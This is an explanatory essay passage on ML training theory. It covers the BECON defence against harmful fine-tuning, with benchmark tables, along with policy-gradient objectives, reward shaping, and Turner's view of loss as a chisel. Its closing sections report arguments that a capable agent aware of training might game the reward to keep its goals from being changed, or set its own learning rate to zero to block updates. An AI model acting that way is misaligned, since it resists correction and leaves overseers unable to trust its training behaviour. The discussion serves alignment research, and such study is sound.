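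The main test simulates a company that fine-tunes its model on 1,000 examples submitted by a customer, a fifth of them harmful. The table shows the percentage of answers to malicious questions that a classifier judged harmful after fine-tuning, for Llama-2-7B and three ordinary tasks. Booster is an earlier defence with a term much like BECON's plateau term.

| Training before release | Film reviews | News topics | School mathematics |
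|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 36.3% | 34.6% | 23.9% |
| Zheng and colleagues' method, adapted | 38.6% | 38.0% | 27.8% |
| Booster | 14.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| BECON, condition-number terms only | 12.5% | 13.6% | 20.1% |
| BECON, plateau term only | 13.1% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| BECON, complete | 11.2% | 13.6% | 3.7% |

The complete BECON method beat the adapted 2025 method by a wide margin, and the model still learned the ordinary tasks. The adapted method did no better than refusals alone, but its designers built the original for attackers who train a single linear layer, and Nguyen's group adapted it. BECON took 5.7 hours to run, compared with 1.5 hours for the adapted method, but it needed less memory.

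Only the mathematics column clearly supports the claim that both properties matter. On news topics, the condition-number terms alone matched the full method. On mathematics with a newer model, Qwen3-4B, they did slightly better than the full method (3.1% against 4.8%). These terms also shrink some harmful gradients, so their success doesn't show that a higher κ caused it.

The defence weakened quickly when the attacker controlled the training and used only harmful data. After five passes through the data, 1.0% of answers were harmful, rising to 27.5% after 20 passes and 52.5% after 100. Multiplying the learning rate by five, with the number of passes fixed, raised the share of harmful answers from 1.0% to 34.3%. Booster did slightly better than BECON at five of the six training lengths and slightly worse at five of the six learning rates, so the condition-number terms brought no clear gain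 here. The comparison also lacks an unprotected model, so we can't tell how much any of the defences delayed harmful fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

Immunisation also reduced some general abilities. Accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, fell from 76.3% to 71.7%, and accuracy after fine-tuning on school mathematics fell from 18.2% to 16.0%.

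### Why another optimiser may not be slowed

The condition number in the bound applies to gradient descent. Adam rescales each weight's gradient, which amounts to a change of units and so changes the curvatures. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) therefore distinguishes the raw Hessian, which governs SGD, from the rescaled Hessian, which governs Adam. According to *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026), momentum can speed Adam up but does not change this rescaled Hessian.

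*Beyond Adam* (2025), a study of fine-tuning models of atoms, analyses optimisers that scale their steps in each direction by λ^(−α), where λ is the curvature in that direction. Up to a constant factor, this changes the condition number from κ to κ^(1−α). With α = ½, a condition number of 1,000 becomes about 32, and the 4,600 steps in the bound become about 143.

The calculation assumes that the rescaling lines up with the directions of curvature, but it often doesn't for optimisers that treat each weight separately. For example, a Hessian with 50.5 in both diagonal entries and 49.5 in the other two has curvatures of 100 and 1. The curvature along each weight's own axis is the same, so rescaling each weight by that curvature leaves the ratio at 100. In tests on artificial problems, *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) found Adam's rescaling less effective for dense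 Hessians, which have many sizeable entries off the diagonal. A high κ under SGD may therefore disappear or remain under Adam, depending on the structure of the Hessian.

Adam's rescaling also makes small gradients a weaker obstacle. With the usual settings and a learning rate of 0.05, Adam halves the toy loss in 12 steps whether it starts at (0.01, 0.01) or (0.0001, 0.0001).

Rosati and colleagues prove a more general limit. For a broad class of defences that slow convergence, an attacker with sufficient knowledge can restore fast training by making the model larger, and the resources this takes grow only linearly.

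### What a convincing evaluation would need

A developer would have to run the harmful fine-tuning to establish resistance, because neither κ nor the gradient at the released weights is enough. The runs should cover several optimisers, with the learning rate tuned for each, and continue long enough to show when the defence fails. Rosati and colleagues tested ten earlier defences at several learning rates, and none withstood ordinary fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues varied the learning rate and the length of training but used only AdamW, mostly on small sets of added weights. When they let the attacker change all the weights, they stopped after five passes through 100 examples, when 5.9% of answers were harmful.

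The harmful data should also come from sources that the developer did not use for immunisation. BECON passed one such test in the fine-tuning-service setting, with 2.5% to 3.0% harmful answers against 11.3% to 15.8% for refusals alone. Tests need repeated runs too, because results can vary widely between random seeds. With RepNoise, another defence, the rate of harmful answers after 20 passes ranged from 15.7% to 44.4% across three seeds. The most useful result would be how much compute it takes to reach a given rate of harmful answers with and without immunisation, along with how much extra compute harmless fine-tuning needs.

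How much delay is enough depends on who controls the training. A company that sells fine-tuning can cap the learning rate and the number of steps, so a modest delay could keep a model within safe limits, but published weights come with no such caps.

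## Is a reward a landscape that training descends?

Immunisation treats fine-tuning as movement across a loss surface. In reinforcement learning, developers let the model act and then reward what it does, instead of giving it correct outputs to copy. In simple cases, we can accurately picture the reward as another surface, which training climbs instead of descending. But this picture leaves out where the training data come from, and it can suggest that the trained model must want the reward.

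### When expected return is a surface

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a game player or a language model, by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, usually with later rewards counting for less. The goal is a policy that maximises the expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes (Lehmann, 2024, *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

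If the policy is a network with weights θ and the environment stays the same, each setting of the weights has one expected return, J(θ). This is a surface in the same sense as a loss landscape. Policy-gradient methods estimate its slope from trials. When the agent takes only one action a, such as giving a complete answer to a question, the slope is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)\big],$$

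where π_θ(a) is the probability of the action and R(a) its reward. The agent samples an action, and training then moves the weights in the direction that makes this action more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The surface, which is the expected reward as a function of θ, is then an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 with slope p(1 − p).

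In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) prove that several popular algorithms for language models climb a surface of this kind when rewards are 0 or 1. REINFORCE climbs p, averaged over the questions. Rejection sampling, which draws answers until some are correct and trains only on those, climbs log p. GRPO compares the rewards for a group of answers to the same question and divides the differences by the spread of those rewards, so it approximately climbs 2 arcsin √p. The table shows the slope of each objective with respect to θ. The GRPO column assumes groups large enough to measure the spread exactly.

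| Probability of a correct answer | REINFORCE | GRPO | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A model flexible enough to answer every question correctly would maximise all three objectives. The algorithms differ in how much weight they give to hard questions during training, and Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to p.

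### The model generates its own data

An agent learns about an action only by trying it. If the rewarded action has a probability of 0.001, the agent has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of trying it at least once in 100 trials. Otherwise, it receives no reward and REINFORCE leaves the weights unchanged. The average slope of 0.001 in the table comes from averaging 999 updates of zero with one update of 0.999. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes this pattern as no learning signal most of the time, followed by an outsized jump.

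With a learning rate of 0.1, REINFORCE needs over 10,000 trials on average to raise p from 0.001 to 0.5, and only about 80 of them earn a reward. Starting from 0.1, it needs about 140 trials. Supervised training on the correct answer would take about 80 steps from 0.001, because the slope of the cross-entropy has size 1 − p, which is largest when p is small. Rejection sampling has the same slope, but at first it must generate 1,000 answers on average to find a correct one. Davis and Recht point out that these algorithms make no progress if neither the model nor its developers can produce any correct answers.

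Rewards that take many values can produce flat regions too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the speed of training depends on the reward variance, which measures how much the rewards differ among the answers a model is likely to give. Suppose a model gives poor and decent answers equally often and almost never an excellent one. A reward model that scores poor, decent and excellent answers 0, 0.01 and 1 ranks them correctly, but the variance is only about 0.000025. Another reward model scores them 0, 1 and 0.5, which wrongly ranks decent answers above excellent ones. Its variance is about 0.25, so training with it improves the answers much faster at first.

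For a language model that already gives decent and excellent answers equally often, the accurate reward model has the higher variance, and the inaccurate one would make the answers worse. So whether a reward gives a steep or flat surface depends on the model being trained as well as the reward.

Low reward variance has a lasting effect, unlike the small gradients near the saddle of the toy loss. Razin and colleagues prove that the higher derivatives shrink along with the gradient, so the gradient can't grow quickly. The minimum time to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount scales as the variance to the power −⅓, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but experiments with sampled gradients on models of up to 8 billion parameters were consistent with it. In some of them, training on an imperfect reward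 model with higher variance worked better than training on the true reward.

### An update that follows no surface

Agents that play games or control robots may act for hundreds of steps, and their designers usually discount later rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of an immediate one. The exact gradient of the discounted return also multiplies the contribution of the action at step t by γᵗ, so actions late in an episode count less. Most implementations discount the rewards but omit this factor, which gives late actions full weight.

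Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, asked whether this simplified update is the gradient of some other objective. They used a standard test, which relies on the fact that differentiating a smooth surface f(x, y) by x and then y gives the same result as differentiating by y and then x. For example, the arrows (−y, x), which circle the origin, are not the gradient of any such surface. If they were, the slope of f would be −y in the x direction and x in the y direction, but differentiating −y by y gives −1, while differentiating x by x gives 1. A walker who followed the arrows once around the unit circle would also have to climb by 2π and end at the starting height, which is impossible.

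Their counterexample has two decisions. The agent continues with probability p₁ or stops, and if it continues, it earns a reward of 1 with probability p₂. A separate weight, θ₁ or θ₂, controls each probability through the same S-shaped curve as before. The discounted return is γp₁p₂, and the simplified update is

$$F = \big(\gamma\,p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2,\;\; p_1\,p_2(1-p_2)\big).$$

The exact gradient has a γ in both parts, but F has one only in its θ₁ part. Differentiating the θ₁ part of F by θ₂ gives γp₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂), while differentiating the θ₂ part by θ₁ gives the same expression without γ. The two derivatives are equal only if γ is 1. For any smaller γ, the update is not the gradient of any function, even within a small region of weights.

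This is harmless in the example, because for any γ above zero both parts of F are positive and training moves towards the best policy. But Nota and Thomas also constructed a case in which training ends at the worst policy. In that case, a single weight sets the probability p of choosing A over B in every state, and γ is 0, so only immediate rewards count.

| Stage | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
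| First decision | +1 | −1 |
| Second decision | −2 | +2 |
| Later result of the second decision | +100 | −100 |

Always choosing A gives the best immediate reward, +1, and the best total, +99. The exact gradient depends only on the first decision and equals 2p(1 − p), so it would raise p, the probability of choosing A. The simplified update also counts the second decision in full, which adds −4p(1 − p). The sum is −2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is between 0 and 1. The agent therefore ends up almost always choosing B, and its total return approaches −99 while the weight falls without limit.

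Nota and Thomas say that longer tasks can produce the same failure with γ at 0.99 or higher. All eight algorithms they reviewed from a popular software library left out the discount on late actions, and only one of the eight papers that introduced them drew attention to this. But the theorem doesn't fully cover these algorithms, because most change the update in other ways. PPO, for example, repeatedly collects a batch of trials and climbs a temporary objective built from it. Each temporary objective has a gradient, but PPO replaces it when it collects the next batch.

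Methods that use the simplified update often work well in practice, and Nota and Thomas do not explain why. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives part of the answer. If each state has its own adjustable probabilities, the simplified update reaches the best possible return, provided that training uses exact averages and could start in any state. The failure above depends on one weight affecting the probabilities in several states, as happens in any neural network. For networks in general, Wang, Zhou and colleagues prove that the error in the update's direction shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ as γ approaches 1.

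The theorem does not affect the language-model algorithms in Davis and Recht's analysis. Those algorithms treat a whole answer as one action, so there are no later actions to discount. The theorem matters more for agents that act over many steps with γ below 1.

### Different rewards can give the same surface

Rare rewards make learning slow, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. This can go wrong. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and may learn to do so repeatedly instead of trying to win.

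Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state s, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for every move from s to s′. Over an episode of T steps, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

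If the final state has zero potential, or the episode never ends and γ is below 1, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends on the starting state but not on the actions, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

Suppose a robot three steps from its goal earns 1 for arriving, γ is 0.9, and the potential is minus the distance to the goal. Walking straight there brings extra rewards of 1.2, 1.1 and 1, which add up to 3 after discounting. If the robot takes one step forward, one back and then walks to the goal, its extra rewards are 1.2, −0.7, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, which also add up to 3 after discounting. The original returns, 0.81 for the direct route and 0.656 for the detour, therefore both rise by exactly 3.

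Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the theorem by showing that, without discounting, the extra rewards around any closed loop add up to zero. A reward for each touch of the ball fails this test, just as the arrows (−y, x) fail it for a surface. Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward that does not come from a potential changes the best policy in some environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing every change to the reward that preserves the best policies in a given task.

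Potential-based shaping therefore raises or lowers the whole surface of expected return without changing its slope. It can still affect how fast the agent learns. In a policy-gradient method, it subtracts Φ(s) from the return that follows each state, which changes the noise in the estimated slope but not its average.

Other agents learn a table of action values, the expected return from each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for these agents, shaping with Φ has the same effect as leaving the reward alone and adding Φ(s) to the starting values. In supervised training terms, shaping is equivalent to changing the starting point, which changes the route training takes.

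This makes shaping a less reliable way to speed up learning than it may seem. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested agents on a 25-by-25 grid, using the true best value of each state as the potential. Even with this ideal potential, whether the agents could quickly recognise good actions depended on their starting value estimates. If these are too low, a poor action the agent has tried can look better than a good one it has not tried.

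*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that the original theorem behind this guarantee requires either an endless task or a final state that the agent cannot leave. If an episode stops after a fixed number of steps, γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the sum, and the agent gains by finishing in a state with a high potential. One alternative is to reduce the extra rewards to zero during training, so the agent finishes learning on the original reward.

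### A loss as a tool

A loss or a reward scores what a model does on training inputs. It doesn't describe the aims the model acquires, and networks with equal loss can work in different ways. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner (2022) builds on this in a broader argument against a common plan for making AI safe, which is to write an objective that captures what people want and then train a model that cares only about that objective.

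Turner compares a loss function to a chisel. It carves circuits into a network, and it doesn't have to resemble the result we want, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. Similarly, someone training a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't value lifted paws, but the treat helps produce the behaviour the trainer wants.

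The policy-gradient formula supports part of this. The reward appears only as a number that multiplies an update, and the network need not receive that number as an input or represent it anywhere. If an agent gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever computations led to the action, which might concern tidiness, the bin or the person watching.

Turner separates four meanings of "loss" that he thinks people confuse:

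- the computation that runs on the training hardware and changes the network
- the mathematical function that this computation implements
- a loss that "represents" a goal, such as writing good novels
- a loss that an agent itself cares about keeping low

He would keep the physical and mathematical meanings and stop saying that a loss represents a goal. Designers should instead describe the thinking they want in the model and explain why a given loss would produce it. Saying that an agent cares about its loss is too imprecise, because an agent that wants accurate predictions differs from one that wants a low number in a computer's memory.

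Turner also argues that the two-step plan would be dangerous if it worked. An agent that cares only about how highly an evaluator rates its plans for making diamonds does not care about diamonds, so it would look for plans that fool the evaluator. He is 95% confident that any such evaluator would have errors to exploit. As evidence that good values can arise differently, he points out that people do not simply maximise the reward signals in their brains. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is an extreme case.

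One reply is that the loss still predicts a lot about how a model will behave. Training tends to correct behaviour that gets a high loss, so it is useful to ask whether a bad behaviour would get one. A model that scores well in many varied situations will probably also score well in similar ones. Turner accepts this for chess, where designers can reward winning, and he agrees that it is generally better to reward good behaviour than bad. The disagreement is about situations unlike those in training, where the score puts no direct limit on what the model does.

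Critics can also object that the chisel view can't be used to predict which circuits a given reward will carve, so it needs to produce better predictions than its rivals. Turner accepts a version of this test, writing that he would become more pessimistic if the view had not led to experimentally confirmed insights within about a year. He values his evidence from people at only about one bit, enough to double the odds in favour of his view, and human brains may differ from neural networks in ways that matter. The chisel view also doesn't rule out that training could carve a desire for reward into a model. Turner thinks this is unlikely to become a model's main aim, but the policy-gradient formula can't show whether he is right.

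### Does training select the goals of a capable agent?

Some AI safety writers draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the gap between rewards and goals. Suppose an agent is very capable, has long-term goals and knows that it is in training. If it scores badly, training may change its goals, so it tries to get the highest reward whatever those goals are. An agent that wants paperclips and one that wants to help people then behave identically and receive the same reward. Training can make such agents more capable, but it doesn't favor any of their goals over others, so the goals could end up being almost anything.

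This argument would apply even if the reward were perfect, because the agent would earn it by behaving as intended for as long as training lasted. The argument is therefore different from the worry that an agent will exploit errors in its reward.

Equal reward alone does not show that the goals would be arbitrary. Training has an inductive bias, meaning it favours some equally good solutions over others, and Wang and Murfet shifted this bias in their bracket experiment by changing the data. Proponents of the argument accept that training may favour some goals, such as those with short descriptions, but reply that developers don't know how to control this bias for goals. The bracket experiment shows that some control is possible in a much easier case, a tiny network that does not model its own training.

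A goal can also persist because training puts no pressure on it. Suppose a weight g affects the agent's goal but not its behaviour in training. Then the g component of ∇log π is zero for every action, so updates don't change g. If the agent acquired a good goal earlier, when its goals still affected its reward, it could keep that goal. Turner likewise recommends focusing on early and middle training, because an extremely capable AI could prevent later updates by setting its own learning rate to zero.

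Proponents answer that real networks don't store goals in a separate weight. As training improves the agent's abilities, it may replace the circuits that held the old goal, and the new ones may hold a different goal. They compare this with grokking, in which a general solution replaces a memorised one. This could happen, but experiments on small networks trained on arithmetic don't show that goals change when agents become more capable.

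The assumption of equal reward may also fail in practice. An agent with an unrelated goal has to work out that earning reward serves that goal, while an agent that directly wants to do the task can skip that step. If the extra reasoning takes time or sometimes goes wrong, the first agent earns slightly less reward, and training does put pressure on its goal. The difference might be too small to matter for a capable enough agent, but nobody has measured how fast it shrinks as capability grows. Until someone does, the argument gives us more reason to doubt that a high training score shows good goals than to expect random goals.

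### Which problems does supervised training share?

A model can score well without having the aims its training was meant to produce, in supervised training as much as in reinforcement learning. A cross-entropy loss, like a reward, measures outputs on training inputs, so a capable agent that wanted to avoid being changed could do well on either.

In supervised training on a fixed dataset, the model's mistakes do not affect which examples it sees. They do when developers train the model on a selection of its own answers, even though each update still has the same form as a supervised one. This dependence on the model's own behaviour comes from the source of the data, whatever developers call the method.

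The non-gradient theorem applies only to discounted rewards over several steps. It holds because changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits, which doesn't happen when training on a fixed dataset. Supervised training with AdamW doesn't follow the gradient of its loss exactly either, but the designer can still check at any time whether the loss on the same data has fallen.

Supervised training has only a trivial counterpart to potential-based shaping, which is adding to the loss a number that depends only on the input. This changes neither the best solution nor any update. In reinforcement learning, shaping can change the agent's reward at almost every step, and how quickly it learns, without changing the slope of the expected return anywhere. Two reward functions can therefore favour the same behaviour but give very different rewards at individual steps, so a designer has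 to compare them by the returns they give to whole policies.
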